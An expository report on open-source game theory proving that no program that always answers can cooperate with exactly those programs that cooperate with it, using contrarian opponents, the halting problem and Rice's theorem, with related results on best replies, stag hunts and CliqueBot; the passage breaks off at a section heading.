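# Why no program can cooperate with exactly those programs that cooperate with it

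## The game, and what a universal conditional cooperator would have to do

In an open-source game, also called a program game, each player submits a computer program, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing an action. This lets players make conditional commitments such as "I will cooperate if you will", which they cannot make in an ordinary one-shot game. The most ambitious such commitment would be to submit a program that cooperates with exactly those programs that cooperate with it. The theory of computation implies that no program that always gives an answer can do this against every opponent.

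### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

The underlying game is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, gives the game the following payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating. The same holds for the column player, so two players who reason this way get 1 each, when mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain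 by changing their own choice alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), any payoffs create the same dilemma if the lone defector gets the most, followed by each player under mutual cooperation, each player under mutual defection, and the lone cooperator.

In the program game the players write programs instead of choosing C or D themselves. If one player submits P and the other submits Q, a computer runs P with the text of Q as its input, and Q with the text of P. The outputs, P(Q) and Q(P), are the two players' actions, and the table gives the payoffs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, who call the field open-source game theory, set the game up in a few lines of code, which in simplified form are:

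```
def outcome(P, Q):
    return (P(text of Q), Q(text of P))

def CooperateBot(opponent):
    return C

def DefectBot(opponent):
    return D
```

CooperateBot and DefectBot ignore what they read. Against each other they produce the outcome (C, D), with payoffs 0 and 4.

The idea came out of a debate about whether rational players who know each other to be rational might cooperate. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard 1988) credits K. G. Binmore with suggesting the study of players who have their Gödel numbers (in effect, their full programs coded as numbers) written on their foreheads. Howard turned this into an imaginary tournament between programs, and learned just before the article went to press that R. P. McAfee had reached the same main result in an unpublished 1984 paper. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, came to the subject from the Internet economy, where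 software agents already bid in auctions for their owners. The paper introduced the subject's central definition, that of a program equilibrium, which is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in this larger game, since no program earns more than 1 against DefectBot. But mutual cooperation can now be an equilibrium too. The dominance argument compares C with D while holding the other player's action fixed, and here that action may depend on the code one submits. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Nobody can get 4 against an unexploitable program, because only a lone defector gets 4, so the best possible payoff is 3. If both players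 submit unexploitable programs that cooperate with each other, neither can gain by switching programs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use this argument in their formal treatment of the game. The earliest program to which it applies cooperates only with exact copies of itself. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz all describe this program.

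### The matching condition

Howard already saw that this left a problem open: how to cooperate with a wider range of opponents without laying oneself open to exploitation. The widest range one could reasonably ask for is every program that cooperates in return. Write U(P) for the action that program U takes when given the code of P. Then U meets the matching condition against P when

U(P) = C if and only if P(U) = C.

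A universal conditional cooperator is a program U that meets this condition against every opponent program P, whoever wrote P and however it works. For a given opponent there are four possible outcomes:

| U(P) | P(U) | Payoffs to the players of U and P | Matching condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 3, 3 | holds |
| D | D | 1, 1 | holds |
| D | C | 4, 0 | broken: P is an omitted cooperator |
| C | D | 0, 4 | broken: P is an exploiter |

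An omitted cooperator is an opponent that cooperates with U while U defects against it. An exploiter is an opponent that defects against U while U cooperates. A program can easily avoid one of these failures if it accepts the other. DefectBot always defects, so it has no exploiters, but every program that cooperates with it is an omitted cooperator. CooperateBot always cooperates, so it has no omitted cooperators, but every program that defects against it is an exploiter. Critch and colleagues treat avoiding the two failures as separate guarantees. A program is never exploited if no opponent can bring it to the outcome (C, D), and it never exploits if no opponent can bring it to (D, C). To meet the matching condition, a program must have both guarantees.

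The two failures affect a player's payoff differently. A player whose program cooperates with an exploiter gets 0 instead of 1, whereas one whose program defects against a cooperator gets 4 instead of 3. Someone interested only in payoffs may therefore see nothing wrong with the second failure, at least when the opponent cooperates unconditionally. LaVictoire and colleagues take this view of CooperateBot, and give the example of a person with a cold. The virus formally counts as a cooperator because it could mutate into something worse and almost certainly won't, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends. This is a fair objection to using the matching condition as a guide to earning the most. But the condition still works as a standard of reciprocity, and a program that defects against CooperateBot doesn't meet it, even if it earns more.

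Two programs can also defect against each other when they could have cooperated. Suppose an opponent cooperates only if it finds a proof, at most ten characters long, that U will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues point out that ten characters are too few even to prove that DefectBot defects. The opponent therefore defects, and U has to defect to match it. The opponent would have cooperated if it could have proved that U would, so both players get 1 only because the search was too short. This report calls such an outcome missed mutual cooperation. LaVictoire and colleagues describe a similar loss between programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. If two programmers code the same idea differently, their programs defect against each other. These cases do not break the matching condition, because both programs defect.

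The condition also does not guarantee that U cooperates with a copy of itself, where one would most expect cooperation. If both players submit U, the condition reads "U(U) = C if and only if U(U) = C", which is true whatever U does. As long as U does not randomise, its two copies take the same action, since they run the same instructions on the same input, but that action may be C or D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two players who each adopt the strategy of imitating the other. There are two ways to satisfy both strategies, and nothing determines which will come about. If one player imitates and the other does the opposite, the two strategies cannot both be satisfied, and the impossibility proof builds on that case. Rubinstein raises the same difficulty against the rule "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C", and adds that the rule is not an algorithm,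 because it describes how the two actions should be related but gives no procedure for arriving at one.

A universal conditional cooperator would therefore be allowed to always defect against its own copies. This makes the impossibility result stronger, because it rules out a program that has to meet only a weak requirement.

### Halting, self-reference and Rice's theorem

To meet the matching condition, U has to return the right action for every P, and the right action depends on what P does when it reads U. Computability theory studies how much one program can determine about another's behaviour. The answers don't depend on the programming language, because all general-purpose languages can compute the same things.

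A program halts on an input if its run comes to an end. Otherwise it runs forever. Here are two programs, neither of which uses its input:

```
def count(x):
    n = 1000
    while n > 0:
        n = n - 1
    return C

def search(x):
    for total = 6, 7, 8, ... without end:
        for all whole numbers a, b, c >= 1 and n >= 3
                with a + b + c + n = total:
            if a^n + b^n = c^n:
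                return C
```

The first runs its loop a thousand times and returns C. The second checks every possible counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and returns C if it finds one. The theorem is true, so the program runs forever, but this is hard to tell from the code, and mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. Running a program for long enough will show that it halts, if it does, but a program that has not halted after a billion steps may still halt at the next one.

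The halting problem asks for a general test: a program H that takes the text of any program P and any input x, always answers, and is always right about whether P halts on x. There is no such program. To see why, suppose that somebody had written H, and use it as a part of another program:

```
def flip(P):
    if H(P, P) = "halts":
        loop forever
    else:
        return C
```

When flip is given its own text as input, it loops forever if H outputs that flip halts. If H outputs that flip does not halt, flip returns C and halts, so H is wrong either way. Rubinstein gives a version of this proof for machines that read one another's descriptions.

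A game needs an action from each player, so a game played by programs needs a rule for those that never output one. Howard sets a time limit. Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, in which every program halts. Duclaux and colleagues admit only a set of programs that all halt with an action when given each other's code. Rubinstein admits every program and assigns each player a default action, which counts as the player's choice if the program fails to produce a valid one. Rubinstein calls this assumption arbitrary, and it is, but it leaves no opponent out. Here the default is D, so running forever counts as defecting.

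With that convention, the matching condition is defined for every opponent. A program is total if it halts with C or D on every input. The impossibility result concerns a total U, but its opponents need not be total. If P runs forever on the code of U, P counts as defecting, so U must halt with D.

In 1938, Stephen Kleene proved the recursion theorem, which implies that a program can use its own source code. More exactly, for every program T that takes two inputs, there is a program e such that, for every x, running e on x gives the same result as running T on the pair (e, x). (If one runs forever, so does the other.) A programmer can therefore write T as if its first input will be the source code of the finished program, and the theorem guarantees that there is such a program, e, which doesn't need its source code as an input.

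It is not obvious that this should be possible. A program cannot simply contain its own full text in quotation marks, because the whole is longer than any quotation inside it. The way round is to store only part of the text and to rebuild the rest from it, as in this instruction:

> Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

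Anyone who follows the instruction writes out all of it, including the quoted part. The same words are used twice, once as a command and once as the text the command works on. Howard uses this technique in a 37-line BASIC program that stores a second copy of 18 of its lines as data.

Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends the halting problem to almost any question about a program's behaviour. It concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than of how it is written. A program can check whether another has fewer than a hundred lines by counting them, because that is a property of the text. Returning C when the input is empty is a property of what the program computes, so two programs that give the same results on all inputs either both have it or both lack it. A property of this second kind is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do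 not. By Rice's theorem, no program that always answers can decide a non-trivial property of what programs compute.

The proof goes back to the halting problem. Take the property of returning C on the empty text, and suppose that a program could decide it. Given any P and x, write

```
def R(y):
    run P on x
    return C
```

If P halts on x, R reaches its last line and returns C on every input, including the empty text. If P runs forever on x, R never reaches that line. The supposed decider, applied to R, would therefore determine whether P halts on x, which no program can do in every case. The argument for other properties is similar.

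The theorem rules out a decider that always answers and is right about every program. A decider can still be right about a restricted class, such as programs without loops. It can also err in only one direction, for instance by never outputting "returns C" for a program that doesn't return C, but failing to identify many programs that do.

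## An opponent that does the opposite: the impossibility proof

No total program meets the matching condition against every opponent. For every program U that always answers with C or D, there is a program P such that one of the two cooperates and the other defects. The theorem has at least three short proofs, each using a different kind of opponent. The differences matter because some opponents never halt and some look like programs nobody would write.

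### The contrarian program

A program that can find out what U is going to do can also do the opposite. The contrarian program K works like this:

```
def K(opponent):
    if opponent(text of K) = C:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

When K plays against a total program U, it first runs U on K's own source code, which the recursion theorem lets K use. This run ends because U is total, and its result is the action U takes in the game because U is deterministic and gets the same input there. K then returns the other action. If U(K) = C, then K(U) = D and K is an exploiter. If U(K) = D, then K(U) = C and K is an omitted cooperator. Either way, U breaks the matching condition.

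K's code does not mention U, so the same K defeats every total program. Reading K beforehand doesn't help U's author. If the author adds a line that makes U defect against K, K cooperates, and if the line makes U cooperate, K defects.

Both programs receive the same information, and U could run K just as K runs U. K can still obtain U's action first because U is total and has to stop at some point. Suppose U runs K for a million steps and defects if K has not halted by then. K runs all of U, including those million steps, obtains D, and cooperates. If U instead waits for as long as K takes, neither run ever ends, and U is not total. K also runs forever when it faces itself, because running K on the text of K starts the same run again. So K is not total, although it halts against every total program.

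A small change turns K into a program that ignores its opponent:

```
def K_U(opponent):
    if U(text of K_U) = C:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

Each U has its own K_U, which contains U's full code as a fixed subroutine. K_U never uses its input, so it takes the same action against every program, the opposite of U(K_U). If U cooperates with K_U, K_U defects against every program, as DefectBot does, and if U defects against K_U, K_U cooperates with every program, as CooperateBot does.

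U takes the wrong action even against the constant contrarian K_U, which acts the same way against every opponent, so U's failure is not due only to opponents reacting to it. Suppose that U acts correctly against the plain two-line versions of CooperateBot and DefectBot. K_U computes the same function as one of them, yet U treats it differently from that one because U has only the program text to go by, and K_U's text is different.

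Strachey (1965) used this trick before the game existed, in a letter to *The Computer Journal* titled "An impossible program", to prove that no program can solve the halting problem. Strachey had heard a proof from Alan Turing in 1953 but had forgotten the details. In the letter, Strachey supposes that a function T can tell whether any routine without inputs terminates, then defines a routine that applies T to itself, loops if T returns "True", and stops if T returns "False". Under the convention that running forever counts as defecting (D), this routine needs only to return C when it stops to be a constant contrarian.

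*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses a simpler opponent to prove a different result: no program X can do as well against every opponent as any program can do against that opponent. For any X, somebody could submit a program Y that cooperates with everyone except X. X gets at most 1 against Y, while every other program gets 3 or 4. X can still meet the matching condition by defecting, because Y defects against X whatever X does, whereas U has no correct action against a contrarian.

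### Proofs from Rice's theorem and the halting problem

The matching condition also fails for a reason that has nothing to do with opponents doing the opposite. Fix a total program U, and consider the property of cooperating with U. A program P has this property if it returns C when its input is the text of U. The property depends only on what P computes, and it is non-trivial, because CooperateBot has it and DefectBot lacks it. By Rice's theorem, no total program can decide it. But if U met the matching condition against every opponent, deciding it would be easy:

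```
def cooperates_with_U(P):
    if U(P) = C:
        return "yes"
    else:
        return "no"
```

So U does not meet the condition. U appears both as the decider and in the property it decides. This does not make the argument circular, because in the property the text of U is only a fixed input, like the empty text in the earlier example of Rice's theorem.

The proof also rules out giving the check to a separate, much larger program V. Rice's theorem applies to V just as it does to U, so no total program of any size can read every program P and correctly report whether P will cooperate with U.

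One can also go straight to the halting problem. Let M be any computation, that is, a program together with a fixed input. M need have nothing to do with the game. Now consider an opponent that carries out M and then cooperates:

```
def wait_M(opponent):
    run M
    return C
```

If M halts, wait_M cooperates with everyone. If M runs forever, so does wait_M, and this counts as defecting. A program U that met the matching condition would therefore cooperate with wait_M exactly when M halts, and anyone who had such a U could solve the halting problem:

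```
def halts(M):
    write out the text of wait_M
    if U(text of wait_M) = C:
        return "halts"
    else:
        return "runs forever"
```

The text of wait_M is easy to write out, since it is the code of M with two lines around it. U is total, so `halts` always answers, and it is always right. But no program can solve the halting problem, so U cannot exist.

The opponent wait_M also shows that cooperation, like halting, is easier to confirm than to rule out. We can list every program that cooperates with U by running all programs on the text of U for longer and longer, but we never know how much of the list is left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives Emil Post's 1944 theorem that a program can decide a set exactly when programs can list both its members and its non-members. No program can decide which programs cooperate with U, so no program can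 list the ones that don't. A program that may run forever can therefore do more than a total one, because it can keep waiting for an opponent that never answers.

### If every opponent has to halt

An opponent that never halts arguably isn't playing, so suppose the rules require every opponent to halt with C or D on every input.

The proof from the halting problem no longer works. If M runs forever, wait_M breaks the new rule. All the other programs of this form cooperate, so U could recognise the form and return C. Rice's theorem does not apply as it stands either, because it concerns the set of all programs, including those that run forever. Even the contrarian K breaks the rule, because it runs forever on its own text.

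The impossibility holds even if every opponent halts and treats everyone alike, because the constant contrarian K_U does both. K_U only runs U once and swaps the result, and U is total, so K_U halts on every input. The failure of Rice's theorem is also less serious than it looks, because a method from one of its proofs still works here. The method uses the recursion theorem to write a program that runs the supposed decider on itself and then makes the decider wrong. For the property of cooperating with U, with U as the decider, that program is K_U.

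This argument needs U to answer on every input, including the texts of programs that the rules exclude. If U only has to answer against permitted opponents, it may run forever on the text of K_U. K_U then runs forever too, so the rules exclude it, and U still meets the requirement. For this reason, the argument doesn't rule out a program that runs its opponent and copies the result. Duclaux and colleagues impose only this weaker condition. Their programs don't have to answer against programs outside the permitted set, and whoever chooses the set can leave K_U out.

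Somebody would also have to enforce the rule. Nakayama uses Rice's theorem in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* to show that no program can decide whether a given program always reaches a decision in the game. Nakayama calls this question far harder than the halting problem and concludes that the players would need an outside umpire with powers that no program has.

The organisers could avoid the need for an umpire by requiring a programming language in which every program halts, since anyone can check whether a text is a valid program in such a language. But if the language has basic text handling and lets one program include another as a subroutine, then for any U written in it, K_U can be written in it too. So no program in the language meets the matching condition against all the others. The proof can fail under a strict time limit, because K_U takes slightly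 longer to run than U. If U uses nearly all the time available, K_U runs out of time before it can return the opposite action.

### How many cooperators an unexploitable program omits

The theorem leaves open whether U fails by having exploiters or by having omitted cooperators. Most authors in this field want a program to be unexploitable, which rules out exploiters. If U is total and unexploitable, it must defect against K_U, because K_U would defect if U cooperated. K_U then cooperates with everyone, including U. Every total, unexploitable program therefore has at least one omitted cooperator, and anyone who has the program's code can construct that cooperator mechanically.

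U omits infinitely many programs. For each number n, there is a constant contrarian that contains n idle lines and runs U on its own complete text, including the idle lines. These programs are all different, and U omits each of them for the same reason. Adding idle lines to a finished K_U would not be enough, because the longer program would still run U on the shorter text, and U might act correctly against the longer one.

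No program can decide which cooperators U omits, either. Let A be the set of programs that cooperate with U, and B the set of programs with which U cooperates. Since U is unexploitable, everything in B is also in A, so A consists of B together with the set O of omitted cooperators. Running U decides whether a program is in B. If another program could decide membership of O, running both would decide membership of A. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide membership of A, so none can decide membership of O. This proves again that O is infinite, since a program can decide membership of any finite set by checking a list.

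Adding a list of trusted programs to U, with K_U on it, produces a new program, U', which has its own constant contrarian, K_U'. The list works for K_U, because K_U cooperates with everyone, including U'. Adding K_U' to the list as well gives U'' and K_U''. A rule that recognises infinitely many programs at once also fails, because the whole argument applies again to any repaired program that is total and unexploitable.

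A program can list the members of O by running all programs on the text of U for longer and longer and, whenever one cooperates, checking whether U defects against it. Now suppose that a total program W never defects against a cooperator. Then W must have exploiters, and by a similar argument no program can decide which programs they are. No program can list them either. If one could, it could also list every program that does not cooperate with W, since these are the exploiters and the programs against which W defects. By Post's theorem, a program could then decide which programs cooperate with W, which is impossible. The author of W therefore cannot find all of its mistakes even one by one, as the author of an unexploitable program can.

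When a program meets an omitted cooperator, its player gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Every total, unexploitable program therefore exploits infinitely many programs that would cooperate with anyone. No total program can have both of the guarantees that Critch and colleagues distinguish.

U's player has no financial reason to mind. The loss falls on the other player, who could have had 1 by submitting DefectBot. So no player who knew the opponent would be U, and wanted to earn as much as possible, would choose a program that cooperates with U when U defects against it. The theorem therefore does not disturb the cooperative equilibria between unexploitable programs. But it is a problem for a player who wants to be fair as well as safe, because every safe total program defects against some opponents that cooperate with it.

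### The objection that contrarians are contrived

There seems to be little reason to submit a contrarian. Whoever writes K_U would need the code of U before the game, and the reward against an unexploitable U is 0. If no one submits contrarians, failing to match them may not matter much.

Barasz and colleagues make a similar point about TrollBot, a program they invented that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with DefectBot. They write that one should not expect a TrollBot to arise naturally, but they have no formal version of this argument.

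The proof from the halting problem uses a more ordinary opponent, wait_M, which does a calculation and then cooperates. It contains no copy of U and does not use its own text. The calculation can be a familiar one, such as searching through the whole numbers for a solution to an equation. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. So it would be enough to consider opponents that each search for a solution to one such equation and cooperate if they find one.

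By the same argument as before, a total, unexploitable U omits infinitely many programs of the form wait_M. If U cooperates with wait_M, then M halts, because otherwise wait_M would exploit U. A program that could also decide which of the remaining computations halt would solve the halting problem.

This answers the charge that the theorem depends on perverse opponents, but part of the objection remains. U could run each opponent for a trillion steps before giving up, and would then omit no program wait_M that finishes within that time. No computable limit covers the running times of all the programs it still omits. Suppose one could compute, from the code of M, a number of steps within which M would finish if it halts and U omits wait_M. One could then solve the halting problem by running U on wait_M and, if U defects, running M for that many steps. Some omitted programs therefore run for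 more steps than a trillion raised to the power of the length of M, and any game played in practice would end long before they finished.

Barasz and colleagues find a related difficulty with slow opponents among programs whose actions depend only on what they can prove about one another. They define a numbered series of programs called WaitFairBot, and report that any program of this kind that defects against DefectBot does not reach mutual cooperation with any WaitFairBot above some number.

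Some omitted cooperators are neither perverse nor slow. Duclaux and colleagues study two programs that search for proofs of at most k symbols. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. A reasonable person might well write CupodBot. Critch and colleagues had left open what happens when these two programs meet. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, in their proof system, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of k. Each program falls back on its default because no proof of what the other will do is short enough for it to find.

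They obtained this from a more general result. Exchanging the letters C and D everywhere in a program's code produces a new program that always takes the opposite action to the original when the two play each other. This exchange turns CooperateBot into DefectBot and DupocBot into CupodBot. The programs and the proof system treat the two actions alike apart from their names, so exchanging the letters in both players' programs must exchange both players' actions. Suppose the original cooperates with the new program. Exchanging the letters in both programs turns each into the other, so the new program must defect against the original. By the same argument, if the original defects, the new program cooperates.

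This applies to every program in their framework that halts against its own exchanged version. Anyone can turn such a program into an opponent that breaks the matching condition by exchanging two letters in its code.

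## A machine that always plays the best reply

Economists found a closely related impossibility result when they asked whether a machine could always act rationally. In game theory, acting rationally means choosing a best reply, an action that earns at least as much as any other given what the opponent does.

Binmore (1987) complained in *Modeling Rational Players* that the theory of games with several moves had at least ten rival notions of equilibrium, each with a serious claim to be the right one. He proposed modeling the players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a program, and letting them exchange code numbers before they play. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, Binmore argues that a rational player must be able to cope with opponents who reason differently and exploit their mistakes. Otherwise the player is like a bridge expert who keeps losing and explains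 that the play was correct and would have won if the others had played correctly too. Binmore thought it irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and did not expect such players to do so.

Treating the players as programs also avoids a logical problem. Suppose a strategy could be any rule that assigns an action to each strategy the opponent might have. *Observable Strategies* (Wärneryd, 2009) shows that if there are at least two actions, no set can contain all such strategies. Given any candidate set, define a new rule that responds to each strategy s in the set with a different action from the one s takes against itself. The new rule differs from every s in its response to s, so it is not in the set. Among programs there is no contradiction, because the program version of this rule, which runs its opponent on the opponent's own text and returns a different action, runs forever when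 it reads itself.

Wärneryd's own solution is to let the players see less. Suppose each player sees only whether the opponent's strategy belongs to class 1 or class 2. There are then four strategies, cc, cd, dc and dd, where the first letter is the action against class 1 and the second the action against class 2. In one of Wärneryd's examples, class 1 contains cc and cd, and class 2 contains dc and dd. The strategy cd meets the matching condition against all four, because the classes separate the strategies that cooperate with it from those that don't. In an open-source game, a program has to work out from the opponent's code whether the opponent will cooperate with it.

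### The stag hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma

A machine B always plays the best reply if, for every opponent m, B(m) is a best reply to m(B). What B has to do depends on the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a lone defector gets 4. If we lower this payoff to 2 and leave the others alone, the game becomes a stag hunt:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **D** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

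The name comes from a story of Rousseau's about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare. Cooperating means staying at one's post. The best replies in the two games are:

| Opponent's action | Stag hunt: payoff from C, from D | Best reply | Prisoner's Dilemma: payoff from C, from D | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3, 2 | C | 3, 4 | D |
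| D | 0, 1 | D | 0, 1 | D |

In the stag hunt, the best reply is to cooperate exactly when the opponent does. This is the matching condition, so a machine B that always plays the best reply is a universal conditional cooperator. We already know that no total program is one, so no total program always plays the best reply in this game.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, D is the best reply whether the opponent plays C or D, so DefectBot plays the best reply against every program. The machine the economists were looking for exists in this game, but it defects even against programs that cooperate with it.

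The stag hunt result still applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the matching condition does not depend on payoffs. A program that met the condition in the Prisoner's Dilemma would also meet it, unchanged, in the stag hunt, and would always play the best reply there. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, but in the stag hunt that player earns 2 instead of the 3 that cooperating would have earned. So in the stag hunt, even a player who cares only about payoffs has a reason to want a program that never defects against a cooperator.

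In *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, Anderlini (1990) proved that no machine always plays correctly given its opponent's choice. (Church's thesis holds that Turing machines can do every calculation that anyone could do by following fixed rules.) Anderlini interpreted this to mean that it is impossible to tell whether a player is rational. Rice's theorem gives a simple example. In the stag hunt, the best reply to DefectBot, which always plays D, is D. If D is also the default action, a machine plays this best reply if it returns D on DefectBot's text or runs forever. This is a non-trivial property of what the machine computes, so no program can decide it for every machine.

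### Machines that may run forever

Rubinstein shows that if machines may run forever, the answer depends on the default actions. Suppose both players in the stag hunt have D as their default. Then a machine can always play the best reply by running the opponent on the machine's own text and returning the result. If the opponent halts, the machine copies its action. If the opponent runs forever, so does the machine, and both players are assigned D, which is the best reply to D. Rubinstein's version obtains its own text by going through a list of all machines until it finds itself.

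The same method works in any two-player game where the default actions form a Nash equilibrium. The machine computes what the opponent will do and returns a best reply. If the computation never ends, both players take their default actions, which are best replies to each other.

Now suppose the default is C for the player who submits B and D for the opponent. The contrarian program, which runs B on the contrarian's own text and returns the other action, then defeats B even if B runs forever. In that case the contrarian also runs forever, and the defaults make B's player cooperate with a defector. With these defaults, no machine of any kind always plays the best reply.

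Rubinstein's own example is a game in which the row player has three actions and the column player two. The row player's payoffs are:

| Row player's action | Payoff if the column player chooses a | Payoff if the column player chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 2 |

A machine that runs forever plays its player's default, which is b for both players. The row player's best reply is a if the column player chooses a, and c if the column player chooses b. Since b is never a best reply for the row player, a row machine that always played the best reply would have to halt with a or c against every opponent. But the column player can submit a machine that runs the row machine on the column machine's own text. If the result is a, the column machine returns b, and the row player gets 1 when c would have earned 2. If the result is c, the column machine returns a, and the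 row player gets 0 when a would have earned 3.

Rubinstein's book is about bounded rationality, the study of decision makers with limited abilities, but Rubinstein doubts that the absence of a perfectly rational machine is a good argument for the subject. Rubinstein thinks simpler limits, such as those on time and machine size, cause more interesting difficulties. This seems right for economics, where nobody expects players to carry out computations of unlimited length. It does not weaken the theorem as an answer to whether a universal conditional cooperator can exist.

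### Rational play against some opponents

Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that two algorithms that know each other's code can nevertheless act rationally if we consider only a natural class of solvable games and only rational opponents. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium, because each action is a best reply to the other. Canning also shows that rational play is possible on many other domains, where a domain is a collection of games and opposing algorithms. But each domain needs its own algorithm, and no algorithm is rational on all of them.

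The constant contrarian from the previous section shows why no single algorithm succeeds on every domain. Any total program B for the stag hunt fails on the domain consisting of CooperateBot, DefectBot and B's constant contrarian. Another program can succeed there by storing the right action for each of the three, since each plays the same action against every opponent. But this new program has its own constant contrarian, and fails on any domain that contains that contrarian.

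Two players who reply rationally to each other may still end up with the worse of two equilibria. In the stag hunt, (C, C) and (D, D) are both Nash equilibria, but each player gets 3 in the first and 1 in the second. Anderlini (1995), in *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games*, studies how players could settle on the better one. In a common interest game, a single pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair, as (3, 3) is here. Anderlini's players are machines that each send one message before acting and do not read each other's code.

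Messages alone are not enough, because there is always an equilibrium in which both players ignore them. Anderlini therefore adds a small chance that a player uses a strategy drawn at random from a computable probability distribution over a sufficiently wide range of strategies. Each player then has some message after which the sender is likely enough to cooperate that the other player's best reply is to cooperate. A player can earn almost 3 by sending this message and then cooperating, so an equilibrium strategy has to earn almost 3 as well. As the chance of a random strategy shrinks to zero, only the efficient payoffs remain.

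Computability causes a different problem when the players meet repeatedly. In the one-shot game, either CooperateBot or DefectBot plays the best reply to any constant opponent, and the only difficulty is knowing which. In a repeated game, a strategy chooses each move from the moves made so far, and a best response has to do as well as possible over the whole sequence. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved that in many repeated games where players value later payoffs less than earlier ones, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some programs have no computable best response. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) determines which games have such programs when players care about their long-run average payoff. In these games, a player may know exactly which program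 the opponent has submitted and still have no program that does as well as possible against it.

### Opponents that reward or punish code

A program can also do badly against an opponent that it predicts perfectly. Program X from the previous section can easily work out that Y, which cooperates with every program except X, will defect. X does badly because Y defects against it alone, and more computing power would not change that.

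TrollBot, which cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot, has a similar effect without singling out a particular program. A program can earn at most 1 against DefectBot, by defecting. It can earn at most 4 against TrollBot, by provably cooperating with DefectBot and defecting against TrollBot. No program can earn the maximum against both, because cooperating with DefectBot earns 0.

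Barasz and colleagues report a more general result for modal agents, which are programs whose actions depend only on what they can prove about how their opponents act. If two modal agents act differently towards some modal agent, there is one that cooperates with the first and defects against the second, and another that does the reverse. So whichever of the two a player submits, some opponent defects against it but would have cooperated with the other. Barasz and colleagues conclude that any useful standard of the best program has to allow for opponents that punish a program for doing well elsewhere.

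They give another example, JustBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates with any program that it can prove will cooperate with it. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because modal agents react only to what a program does, and JustBot does the same as FairBot against every modal agent. But a program that compares texts can exploit JustBot by cooperating with the exact text of FairBot and defecting against everything else.

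None of this prevents a program from meeting the matching condition, because a program can match each opponent's action without being the most profitable choice to submit.

Rubinstein likewise separates choosing an action from choosing a machine, and extends the equilibrium argument for mutual cooperation to other games. Rubinstein calls an outcome enforceable if each player has an action that limits the other player's payoff to at most what that player gets in the outcome, and states that every enforceable outcome is an equilibrium outcome of the game between machines. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is enforceable because it gives each player 3, and a player who defects limits the other to at most 1. An outcome that gives one player 4 and the other 0 is not enforceable, because the player with 0 can secure at least 1 by submitting DefectBot.

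## A program that recognises its own family

The program that Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz described cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Barasz and colleagues named it CliqueBot:

```
def CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent = text of CliqueBot:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

CliqueBot always returns an answer. It cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, and those programs cooperate with it, so no program can exploit it.

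CliqueBot needs its own text for the comparison but receives only its opponent's. In Tennenholtz's setting the computer holds both programs as files, so a program can simply include the test "P1 = P2". In other settings the program has to produce its own text, and the recursion theorem guarantees that it can. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, gives a construction that works in any general-purpose language. For CliqueBot, we start with a version that receives both texts:

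```
def T(own_text, opponent):
    if opponent = own_text:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

We then write a program F that takes the text of any program M and outputs the text of the following program, without running it:

```
def R(opponent):
    own_text = M(text of M)
    return T(own_text, opponent)
```

Finally, we run F on the text of F. The output is the program R with F in place of M, so its first line computes F(text of F). That is how we obtained the program's text in the first place, so the first line gives R its own text, and R does what CliqueBot is meant to do.

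### A program that behaves just like CliqueBot

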